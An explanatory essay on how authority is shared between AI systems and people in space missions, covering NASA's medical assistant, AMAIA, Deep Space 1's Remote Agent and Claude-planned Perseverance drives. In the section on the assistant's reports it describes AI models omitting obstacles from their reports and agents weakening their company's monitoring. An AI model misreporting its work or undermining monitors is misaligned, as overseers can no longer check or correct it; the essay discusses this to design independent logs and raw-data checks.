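Unlike Daphne-AT, NASA's Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant uses a language model. It can therefore respond to medical complaints that nobody listed in advance, but it can also give fluent advice that is wrong. NASA wants it for crews that have to treat a patient without a doctor, which could happen even with a doctor aboard if the doctor is the one who needs treatment.

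### What the assistant does and who decides

The crew medical officer is the astronaut who treats the rest of the crew and doesn't have to be a physician. The flight surgeon is a physician on Earth who looks after the crew's health. In *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025), Google presents the assistant as support for either one.

A consultation follows the order of an ordinary doctor's visit. The assistant asks about symptoms and medical history, guides a physical examination, lists possible diagnoses with tests to tell them apart, and proposes a plan of care. *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation* (Nelson, Al and colleagues, 2025) outlines these stages. The 2025 prototype accepted speech, text and images, according to TechSpot's *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy*.

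The assistant only advises the medical officer, who decides what treatment to give. Near Earth, the flight surgeon can object before anyone acts. On the way to Mars, the only person able to check the advice in time might be a geologist with some medical training. The geologist could notice that the assistant has confused the left ear with the right, or that the patient has already had morphine, but would be much less likely than a physician to notice that it has chosen the wrong antibiotic.

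### From Google's cloud to an onboard computer

The 2025 prototype ran on Google's Vertex AI cloud service, so it needed a connection to Earth. But NASA owned the app's source code and was also testing models small enough for local hardware. In slides from February 2025 with the same title, Nelson and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The smaller model scored 78.5 percent on a simulated medical examination and the larger one 75 percent. The gap is too small to say which is better, so being limited to a small onboard computer may not be a great handicap.

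By May 2026, NASA had also connected the assistant to a handheld ultrasound scanner, streams of health data and software that guides an astronaut through a scan (Le, 2026, *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk*). It had arranged to use UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. The scanner worked with the system during a simulated mission, but Le gives no figures for how often the resulting diagnoses were right.

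In *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*, Tarre (2026) reported in June that the assistant could now run without the cloud or any other connection, using RamaLama, open-source software backed by Red Hat. NASA was testing it on a copy on Earth of the space station's Spaceborne Computer, with one kind of model for medical reasoning and another for images. RamaLama packages each model in a container, which bundles a program with what it needs to run. This lets engineers check exactly which version gave a piece of advice, but not whether the advice was good. The team planned more tests on the ground before showing the system to NASA's leadership.

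Containers would also help a flight surgeon run an identical copy of the assistant on Earth. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so the surgeon's copy might rank the diagnoses differently even with the same inputs. The surgeon could reproduce the advice only if the spacecraft sent the model's settings and the full conversation as well as the patient's data.

Language models have already reached the space station in a less risky role. In April 2025, Meta and the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton announced Space Llama, a system for the station's Spaceborne Computer-2 that would answer astronauts' questions from technical documents without a link to Earth. Astronauts who doubt an answer can check it against the document, but a medical officer often can't check a diagnosis this way because it depends on the patient.

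The French space agency's offline assistant, AMAIA, can also operate equipment. Baron, Marche and colleagues explain in *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations* (2025) that a simple program handles common requests, such as switching on a light, typically in under 200 milliseconds. If the program can't confidently classify a request, it passes the request to a language model, which selects a tool and uses the result to choose the next step. One tool searches the onboard manuals and gives the model the relevant passages, to reduce the chance that it makes up an answer. A crew has tried AMAIA at the Mars Desert Research Station, a simulated Mars base in Utah.

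AMAIA can read an astronaut's pulse from a smartwatch and switch off a fan. These powers need different permissions, even if an astronaut asks for both in the same way. A wrong pulse reading is easy to check, but switching off the wrong fan could spoil the air for everyone.

### A robot that fetches the scanner

In October 2026, NASA and Google announced a robot that extends the medical project, which Dille calls a proof of concept (*NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions*, 2026). The robot would mostly move cargo and tools. If an astronaut had severe back pain that might be caused by a kidney stone, it could also fetch and prepare the ultrasound scanner. The crew medical officer would interpret the images and decide on treatment, according to ICT&health's *NASA and Google test AI-powered robot for space missions* (2026).

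The headline of *Google and NASA build AI medical robot for Mars missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an 85 percent success rate and calls this an early stage. If fetching, unpacking and positioning a scanner each succeeded 85 percent of the time, the robot would complete all three about 61 percent of the time. Such failures would be a nuisance, but the crew would see them and could fetch the scanner themselves.

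The developers also want the robot to take vital signs or perform a simple ultrasound scan on a spoken command, under the medical officer's supervision, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Робот NASA і Google допоможе астронавтам під час майбутніх польотів на Марс* (2026). This would give the robot more influence over the diagnosis, because the officer would still interpret the image but the robot would control where the scanner points. If the robot aims badly, the officer may see a clear picture of the healthy tissue next to the stone and miss the stone.

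### Three cases and three doctors

NASA tested the assistant with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which medical schools use to see whether students can apply what they know. A student works with a simulated patient while an examiner scores each part of the work. This is more demanding than a multiple-choice test because the student must first ask the right questions.

In NASA's version, a human volunteer played the crew medical officer and worked with the assistant on simulated cases. The scoring had six components: introduction, history, physical examination, clinical reasoning, treatment and communication. One of the scorers specialised in anaesthesia and pain medicine, another in obstetrics and gynaecology, and the third was an internist and astronaut. Nelson and colleagues reported these results in June 2025:

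| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| Ankle injury | 88% |
| Ear pain | 80% |
| Flank pain (pain in the side or back, below the ribs) | 74% |

The percentages rate the whole consultation, not the chance of a correct diagnosis. If the six components counted equally, an assistant that got full marks on five and none on treatment would score 83 percent. That is higher than the score for ear pain, even though following the assistant's treatment advice could kill the patient.

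Correlations between the scorers' marks ranged from 0.74 to nearly 1, which Nelson and colleagues call strong agreement. But correlation measures whether marks rise and fall together, so it would be 1 even if one doctor always gave exactly 20 points more than another. The slides also don't show whether the calculation used individual checklist items or only the three case scores. With only three scores, unrelated marks would reach a correlation of 0.74 or more about 23 percent of the time.

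In a conference abstract, Nelson and colleagues report that the assistant sometimes had trouble with complex cases that depended on context, and that it did better at diagnosis than at treatment. They also question whether such examinations can cover the full range of cases on a mission or the difficulties of working in space. In their slides, they list bias as another limitation and include the lesson that the "Prompt is EVERYthing". The prompt consists of the instructions that developers write for the model. If it matters that much, rewording it should trigger a new examination, even if the model hasn't changed.

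Google's statement that early results "showed promise for reliable diagnoses" seems fair as a reason to continue, but three cases are too few to establish reliability. The published results also don't compare the assistant with a volunteer treating the same patients using only a good medical manual. A crew would have a manual anyway, so the assistant helps only if it improves on that. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, though, and a newer model would probably do better.

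### Flank pain 20 light-minutes from Earth

NASA has its own detailed story of flank pain on the way to Mars, in Nusbaum's *Exploration Medical Capability Medical Scenarios* (2021). The ship's physician develops severe pain in her left side that spreads to her groin, and she starts vomiting. Another crew member, the crew medical officer, takes her vital signs and gives her morphine, partly under her direction. An imagined onboard medical system lists the possible causes, with a kidney stone the most likely. The crew doesn't contact Earth until after this.

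With a delay of 20 minutes each way, the crew should write sooner. Suppose the pain starts at 14:00 and the surgeon needs 15 minutes to consider each message. If the medical officer first examines the patient, scans her and tests her urine, and writes at 14:40, the reply arrives at 15:35. A short message at 14:10 would bring a first reply at 15:05, and the scan could follow when it was ready. The first message might read:

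> MEDICAL, MESSAGE 1 (sent 14:10, earliest possible reply 14:50)
>
> She has had severe left flank pain since 14:00, spreading to the groin, and is vomiting. Her blood pressure is 155/90, her pulse is 110, and her temperature is 37.2 °C. We checked her allergies and gave her 4 mg of morphine at 14:08. The assistant ranks a kidney stone first, but we have not scanned her yet. We will send urine results and the full ultrasound video. If her blood pressure drops, we will start the shock plan without waiting for your reply. What would make you recommend draining the kidney?

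The second message should contain the scan itself, the laboratory results, the times of any further drugs and the assistant's advice. It should also describe anything the medical officer did differently from that advice, and why.

In Nusbaum's story, the tests show a large stone and a probable infection. Earth recommends a nephrostomy tube, which drains the kidney through the patient's back. The medical officer gives antibiotics, watches a training video sent from Earth and inserts the tube. The patient then goes into septic shock, in which an infection causes a dangerous drop in blood pressure. After two litres of fluid, her pressure is only 73/42. The medical officer decides to give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, but first consults Earth and waits for an answer.

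That wait would take at least 40 minutes, or 55 if the surgeon needed 15 to think, and the patient might not survive it. When her breathing later begins to fail, the medical officer squeezes air into her lungs by hand while consulting Earth about putting her on a ventilator, and this consultation could also take nearly an hour. The story doesn't give times for these exchanges. It was written partly to estimate how much data a spacecraft must transmit, and as a plan for dividing authority it leaves too much with Earth.

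The timing condition suggests a different division:

| Decision | Can it wait for the surgeon? |
|---|---|
| Check breathing and circulation, and relieve severe pain | No |
| Scan the kidney, test urine and take blood | No reason to wait, since Earth needs the results |
| Start antibiotics for a probable infection with a blocked kidney | No, once the crew has taken samples |
| Insert a drain | For one exchange, if the patient is stable |
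| Treat falling blood pressure | No |
| Support failing breathing | No |
| Choose how to remove the stone | Usually, once the kidney is draining |
| Plan her recovery and return to duty | Yes |

Most of the decisions that can't wait are about treatment, which is also where the assistant scored worse. A better model might help, but flight surgeons could also write plans for urgent treatments in advance, with doses and the readings that should trigger them. The assistant would then find the right plan and check it against the patient's allergies and the drugs she has already had. The medical officer could start treatment within these preapproved limits and inform Earth afterwards.

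The surgeon's first reply should also cover what might happen next, because advice that assumes a stable patient with a kidney stone could be useless by the time it arrives. Training videos for likely procedures should be on board before launch, because a reply to a request takes at least 40 minutes and could take two weeks during solar conjunction.

The patient can help, since she is the best doctor on the ship, but pain and morphine will affect her judgment. Before she gets any drug that might make her drowsy, the medical officer could ask her which changes would worry her most. After that, somebody else should have the final say on her treatment.

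### Widening authority in stages

A medical AI on Earth is already gaining authority in steps. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription and can catch mistakes before they reach anyone. For patients 101 to 500, the software prescribes and a physician reviews the decision afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. The software can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

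The stages make sense when there are many similar cases. Even if the software made no mistakes in the first 100, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The table gives the same limit for other numbers of cases:

| Cases without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

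A crew of four might consult its medical assistant 30 times in three years, about anything from a rash to a broken tooth. That is too few cases to complete Utah's first stage. The cases also wouldn't be interchangeable, because good advice about 20 sore throats is weak evidence of how the assistant would handle septic shock.

NASA could instead take the assistant through these stages before launch. It could test the same version on hundreds of simulated patients, with non-doctors carrying out the advice. Remote clinics or Antarctic stations could then use the assistant with real patients, who have problems that exam writers didn't anticipate. NASA would need a separate record of how well the assistant handles each kind of decision. It might let the assistant recommend a painkiller without review long before letting it choose a drug for shock. If the model or prompt changed, NASA would have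 to repeat at least part of the process.

Even then, some uncertainty would remain, because weightlessness changes the body and few astronauts have been seriously ill in space. The crew may have to use the assistant for rare emergencies anyway. If a medical officer working alone would choose the right treatment half the time and the assistant would raise that to 70 percent, the crew should use it, although no hospital would accept that rate for routine care.

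One advantage of small numbers is that a flight surgeon could easily review all 30 consultations instead of a sample. Except during a blackout, the surgeon could also approve non-urgent treatment before it starts, since a patient with a mild rash can wait an hour. Reviewers should be able to reduce the assistant's authority as well as extend it. One serious error might be enough to require approval again for that kind of treatment until engineers understand what went wrong.

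### Can Earth rely on the assistant's own account?

This review depends on the information that reaches Earth. A busy medical officer might let the assistant write the report, and the flight surgeon would then learn about the patient mainly from the software whose advice the surgeon needs to check.

A report can mislead by leaving something out. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tests in which the company's new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions, and the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. NASA's assistant does a different job, so nobody can infer its rate of omissions from these tests, but they show that newer models don't automatically give fuller reports. OpenAI has also described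 agents that weakened the company's monitoring of them.

A poor scan might be the medical equivalent of a missing file. Suppose gas in the patient's bowel hides a third of her kidney. The assistant correctly reports "no large stone seen" but doesn't mention the hidden part. The gap is obvious in the video, but a surgeon who reads only the summary may advise the crew to wait. An omission is hard to notice from the report alone because there is no suspicious statement to check.

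Raw data are the readings, images and recordings before the assistant interprets them. They let the surgeon reach a separate diagnosis, and they also help when the assistant is honest but mistaken. In Nusbaum's story, the medical officer calls out vital signs and the medical system saves them by voice recognition. If it records a pulse of 113 as 130, both its advice and its report will use the wrong number. A reading sent directly from the monitor would reveal the error.

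Independent logs are records that the assistant can't write or change. A drug cabinet could record when someone opens it, and a ventilator could store its own settings. If the assistant reports that the patient got antibiotics at 14:50 but the cabinet stayed shut until 15:40, the surgeon knows to ask what happened. The assistant may have recorded a planned dose as given, which is an easy mistake in an emergency.

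Baron and colleagues designed AMAIA so that people can audit the language model's reasoning steps and its use of tools. The log of tool use is more dependable than the written reasoning, provided that separate software keeps it, because it can show, for example, that the model requested a blood oxygen reading and got no answer. The model produces the written reasoning itself, but that reasoning may still help an investigator find a mistake.

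Sending everything might take too long. Nusbaum assumes that sending a 20-minute high-definition training video in ten minutes requires about 7.5 megabytes per second, which adds up to 4.5 gigabytes. At a tenth of that speed, the video would take an hour and 40 minutes to send. Vital signs and logs are much smaller, so they can go first, followed by still images, short clips and finally the full video. The assistant shouldn't be the only one to choose the clips, because it might leave out the part of the scan it had misread. The medical officer could pick some, and a simple program could add others at fixed intervals.

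## Spacecraft without crews: acting within limits approved on Earth

Supervising software on another planet would be new to doctors, but controllers of robotic spacecraft have done similar work for decades. They can't steer a distant probe in real time, so they decide in advance what it may do on its own, give it a safe way to stop, and study its records afterwards. With no crew to endanger, they have been able to experiment more freely.

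### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let an AI system called Remote Agent run parts of Deep Space 1, a probe it had launched the previous October to test 12 new technologies. Controllers usually send a probe a list of timed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals. These included spending an hour a day working out the probe's position and running its ion engine for at most 12 hours (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*).

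Remote Agent had three main parts:

- The planner turned the goals into a schedule. To find the probe's position, for example, it asked the navigation software which asteroids to photograph and added the turns needed to point the camera.
- The executive broke each task into commands, sent them and checked the results.
- The diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out what had failed, then suggested a repair.

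Remote Agent could escalate a problem in steps. If the camera stopped responding, the executive would first try a quick fix from Livingstone, such as turning it off and on. If that failed, it would request a new plan from the planner that still met the goals. For anything more serious, the software would stop and wait for Earth, according to *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). A new plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute, so replanning suited only problems that could wait that long.

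Controllers could disable Remote Agent with a single command, and so could the probe's ordinary fault protection software. A separate program carried every message between Remote Agent and the rest of the probe. To shut Remote Agent down, this program would cut off the messages and then stop Remote Agent itself, so the shutdown didn't depend on Remote Agent working properly. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) say in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that this helped convince the mission's managers that controllers could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

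From January 1999, a board of senior team members reviewed every proposed change to the software. It rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten, because each change altered a program that had already passed many tests. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and limit the software to goals that wouldn't trigger it. This was sensible with little time left for testing, but it could protect the probe only from bugs the team knew about.

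### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. California time on 17 May. The team worried when the planner searched for its first plan in a way they had not seen in ground tests. The plan was correct, and the team later found that the probe's file of asteroid targets differed from the copy on Earth. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort was "a surprising mirror of the objections of the critics of autonomy". Remote Agent then handled a simulated fault in the camera's switch and started the engine.

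At about 7 the next morning, controllers noticed that Remote Agent had not switched the engine off as planned. It sent Earth a short message about every significant event, including messages between its own parts, so the team could tell that it was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan. They used its low-level commands to collect more information and then ended the experiment. They had time to investigate before deciding because the probe was healthy and an ion engine pushes very gently.

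By late afternoon they had found the cause. Two tasks in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, which programmers call a deadlock. It can happen like this:

1. Task A checks for a new signal from task B and finds none.
2. Task B sends a signal.
3. Task A, relying on its earlier check, goes to sleep until the next signal.
4. Task B waits for a signal from task A, which is asleep.

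The fault occurs only if the signal arrives in the brief gap between task A's check and its sleep. The remedy is to make the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

The same code had run thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues also report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the error did not appear in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight testbed. The timing that causes the deadlock depends on what else the computer is doing, which can differ in flight. Even under identical conditions, 3,000 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below one in 1,000. At that rate, a program that ran the code 100 times a day would have nearly a 10 percent chance of a deadlock each day.

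Havelund's group had a better method for this kind of error, model checking, which examines every possible order of events in a simplified version of a program. In 1997 they used it on part of the executive and found five errors, one of which had the same pattern as the later deadlock. But they were evaluating the method and did not have the resources to check everything, and programmers wrote the faulty code after the study ended. After the deadlock, the group found the error in the executive's code in a weekend, with only a rough hint about the failure.

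A modern language model is far too large for such an exhaustive check, but the program that decides which of the model's commands reach the spacecraft may be small enough. A crew would most need certainty about that program.

The team quickly wrote a correction for the deadlock, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. Instead, they accepted a new six-hour scenario that the team had built and tested overnight. The team also prepared a procedure in case the deadlock returned. On Friday 21 May, Remote Agent ran the new scenario and met the experiment's remaining objectives, with the original bug still in its code.

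A message about the ion engine also got lost between two programs that day, leaving Remote Agent with incorrect information about the engine's state. The error did no harm, but in the Loop A replay, a similar error in the valve's reported position could have killed a crew.

### Planning a Mars drive with Claude

The Perseverance rover on Mars has used a program called On Board Planner since 5 October 2023, according to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026). People on Earth still choose the activities, but the planner adjusts their timing to conditions on Mars and to how long each activity actually takes. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the planner had carried out more than 12,000 activities over more than 700 Martian days by December 2025. The planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 percent,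 according to *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026).

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, a general-purpose AI model from the company Anthropic. Claude worked on Earth and never controlled the rover directly. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* together give the steps:

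1. Claude studied images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised it. It wrote the result in the rover's command language.
2. Engineers reviewed the route and made small changes. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so they divided that part of the route more finely.
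3. A simulation of the rover checked the commands, covering more than 500,000 telemetry variables.
4. Engineers sent the plan to Mars.
5. Perseverance followed the waypoints, while its AutoNav system steered around obstacles between them.

Anthropic describes the simulation before the engineers' changes, so the order of steps 2 and 3 is uncertain. The order matters because a last-minute change can introduce a new mistake, and only a simulation of the final version would catch it. JPL's release doesn't mention the changes, and its introduction describes the AI as creating a route "without the input of human route planners". That may fairly describe the first draft, but people helped shape the route that Perseverance followed.

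The checks use different information and catch different errors. What each can miss is an inference from the information it uses.

| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers look at ground-level images | Terrain that is hard to judge from orbit, such as sand ripples | Hazards outside the pictures or under the surface |
| Simulation | Commands that the rover's software can't use, and paths that lead into known hazards | Hazards missing from the simulated terrain |
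| AutoNav | Nearby obstacles that nobody saw in advance | A bad overall route, because it can't plan far ahead |
| Limits on tilt and wheel slip | Ground that is steeper or looser than expected | Trouble that develops before the rover reaches the limit |

The engineers could improve the route because they had images Claude didn't have. Rechecking the same orbital pictures would have been a weaker check. Similarly, a late confirmation from Earth provides little assurance if controllers rely on the diagnosis they are confirming.

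Once the drive began, people could do very little. On 10 December, Perseverance covered the 246 metres in two and a half hours, about 1.6 metres a minute. At the distance Anthropic gives, 362 million kilometres, a signal takes 20 minutes each way. Even with a continuous link, a rover in trouble would have driven another 66 metres before a command to stop arrived. AutoNav and the rover's own limits were therefore the only protection against problems nobody had foreseen.

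The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve their route-planning time. This figure comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, and two drives are too few to show how often Claude would choose a dangerous route. The saving is plausible, though, because reviewing a route is usually quicker than drawing one. NASA might be tempted to cut the review to save even more time, but the ripples were found during that review.

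### Limits approved in advance

Remote Agent and Perseverance could both act without asking people first, as long as they stayed within preapproved limits. Some limits concern equipment. Remote Agent could operate the engine, the camera and several power switches, but the mission's managers were worried about temperatures and didn't want it to switch the camera off. Other limits concern amounts, such as 12 hours of thrust, or conditions, such as how far a rover may tilt.

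A limit on commands would not have stopped the deadlock, because Remote Agent's mistake was failing to send a command. Limits also have to cover actions that a machine fails to take. A simple timer outside Remote Agent could have switched the engine off if the planned shutdown was an hour late.

People can adjust the limits as they gain experience. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe how higher tolerances for tilt and slip helped Perseverance cross steep, fractured slopes on the rim of Jezero Crater. Setting such a limit involves a trade-off between lost time and risk to the rover. Suppose a rover loses 20 days a year by stopping on slopes it could have handled. A looser limit would prevent these stops but add a 1 percent chance each year of losing the rover. If the rover has five years of work left, this risk amounts to an average loss of about 18 days a year, so the looser limit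 is just worthwhile. If four people were aboard, nobody would accept a 1 percent chance of disaster to save 20 days.

It is also hard to know where software stops being reliable. Bernard and colleagues struggled to define the bounds within which Remote Agent was guaranteed to act correctly, because they had no method for describing how it would behave in new situations. It is easier to list what a spacecraft must never do, such as point its camera at the Sun, than every situation its software can handle, so there is reason to put the firmest limits on outcomes.

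### Safe mode

When a robotic spacecraft has a problem it can't solve, it can enter safe mode. Badger, Higbee and colleagues (2018), in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, define this as a state in which the spacecraft stops all but its most essential functions. Its temperature is stable, it can receive commands, and it is gaining electrical energy or at least not losing any. In terms of the timing condition, safe mode makes the time to harm as long as possible, so that engineers on Earth can find a solution and send it.

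Safe mode can disrupt a mission even when it works. Eleven days before Remote Agent took over, an unrelated fault put Deep Space 1 into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The mission then needed time to prepare for an asteroid encounter, so Remote Agent got one week instead of the planned three.

Safe mode is also unsuitable at some moments of a robotic mission. A probe that shuts down its engine halfway through braking into orbit may fly past the planet, so it has to finish the manoeuvre before entering safe mode, even if it has a fault.

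### When people are on board

Stopping is dangerous much more often when a spacecraft carries a crew. In an appendix to the study by Badger and colleagues, Jeremy Frank, who led the 2012 habitat test, and the astronaut Stan Love explain that life support and interior lighting have to keep running in safe mode. Life support uses a lot of power and produces a lot of heat, which leaves the ship less spare power and cooling. A crewed ship also has more equipment that can fail, and many more of the possible failures are critical.

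Suppose a damaged ship can generate 2.5 kilowatts. Without a crew, its essential equipment needs only 1 kilowatt, so it can wait for Earth indefinitely. If keeping a crew alive takes another 2 kilowatts, the ship falls half a kilowatt short, and a 20-kilowatt-hour battery can cover the shortfall for only 40 hours. That is ordinarily plenty of time to ask Earth a question, but not during solar conjunction. A crewed ship's safe mode therefore needs a known time limit, and the crew needs a plan for what to do before reaching that limit.

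Badger and colleagues want such ships to recover as many of their systems as they safely can before involving Earth, instead of dropping quickly into safe mode. This gives the software more responsibility than a rover's software has, because it must choose and carry out repairs. A sensible compromise would be several fallbacks. For example, the software could stop a scientific experiment without asking Earth, but would switch to a backup air system before shutting down a faulty one.

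Unlike a rover, people on board may also disagree with the plan, and an astronaut may know something that the people who approved a limit did not. Suppose the software is allowed to close a hatch whenever the pressure in a module drops below a certain level. This is a good rule for saving the ship, but somebody may still be in the module. The crew could use the override that NASA's rules normally require, if they can reach it in time. A better limit would require the software to check where everyone is first, and would specify how much pressure the ship can lose while the software waits.

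A crew that can relax any limit at will may do so because an alarm is annoying, but if only Earth can change a limit, the crew may be stuck with it during a communications blackout. One solution would be to let the crew relax a limit for a fixed time, after which it would take effect again unless they renewed the exception. The ship would report the change and the reason for it to Earth.

A crew can do things that no rover can. Love and Frank point out that astronauts can smell burning, hear a pump beginning to rattle or look out of the window to see which way to point the solar panels. Love and Frank want the software to offer alternatives with a recommendation, accept information from the crew, predict the effects of a choice and explain its actions. It should ask permission before some critical actions, but it may have to act alone when the crew is asleep or incapacitated.

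### An empty ship in orbit around Mars

On some Mars missions, the crew would leave the ship in orbit and live on the surface, so the ship would need to work both with and without people. Badger and colleagues studied how it could manage its own systems while empty, during a Mars stay of about 500 days. They call this period dormancy, although most of the ship's systems would keep running.

The study assumes that the ship would have to manage without Earth for two to three weeks during solar conjunction, longer than the nearly two weeks that Parisi and colleagues expect. The ship would also lose contact for an hour on every two-hour orbit, when Mars was in the way. The crew on the surface could send it commands in an emergency, but only when it was in range. The study therefore requires that no fault become critical within the first several hours, so that the surface crew has a chance to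 respond. Engineers would have to achieve this by designing the ship with backups and automatic responses.

A program called the vehicle systems manager would coordinate the ship, doing some of the work of mission control. Authority would move roughly as follows:

| Period | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| The crew leaves | Runs many of the procedures for shutting systems down | Earth may help, with a delay |
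| Empty, in contact with Earth | Follows a schedule covering days or weeks, revises it when necessary and handles urgent faults | Earth sends the schedule and works on slower problems |
| Empty, during conjunction | Runs the ship without Earth | The surface crew can intervene in an emergency |
| The crew returns | Prepares the ship, then asks permission for some critical actions | The crew takes back many decisions |

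Whether the software may act alone would depend on how soon a fault becomes critical and how confidently the software can identify the correct response. If a fault can wait, the software collects data for Earth. If it is urgent and the response is clear, the software acts. The difficult case is an urgent fault with two possible causes that call for different repairs. Badger and colleagues leave this case for further research, but often the software could begin with a step that helps whichever cause is correct. If a battery is draining because of either a bad cell or a short circuit in a heater, switching the heater off saves power while the software tests the battery.

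The manager would have to record its reasons as well as its actions. If it switched off equipment to protect the battery, the returning crew would need to know why before switching it back on. After 500 days there might be hundreds of such changes, so the crew would also need a short list of those still in effect.

Some limits would have to change before anyone came aboard. An empty ship might keep its oxygen low to prevent fires, for example, but it would have to restore breathable air before the crew arrived. Setting a fixed date would be risky because the ship is also the crew's refuge if something goes wrong on the surface, and they could arrive months early with an injured person during a communications blackout. The software would need to start restoring the air as soon as the crew called or left the surface, and it should then be unable to lower the oxygen again until the crew authorizes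 it.

This design exists only on paper. The space station has only a limited program for running procedures automatically, which Badger and colleagues consider a weak comparison. They leave the detailed division of work between astronauts and software to a later study. NASA could rehearse the handover near the Moon, where a crew returning to a ship in the wrong state could still ask Earth for help and get an answer within seconds.
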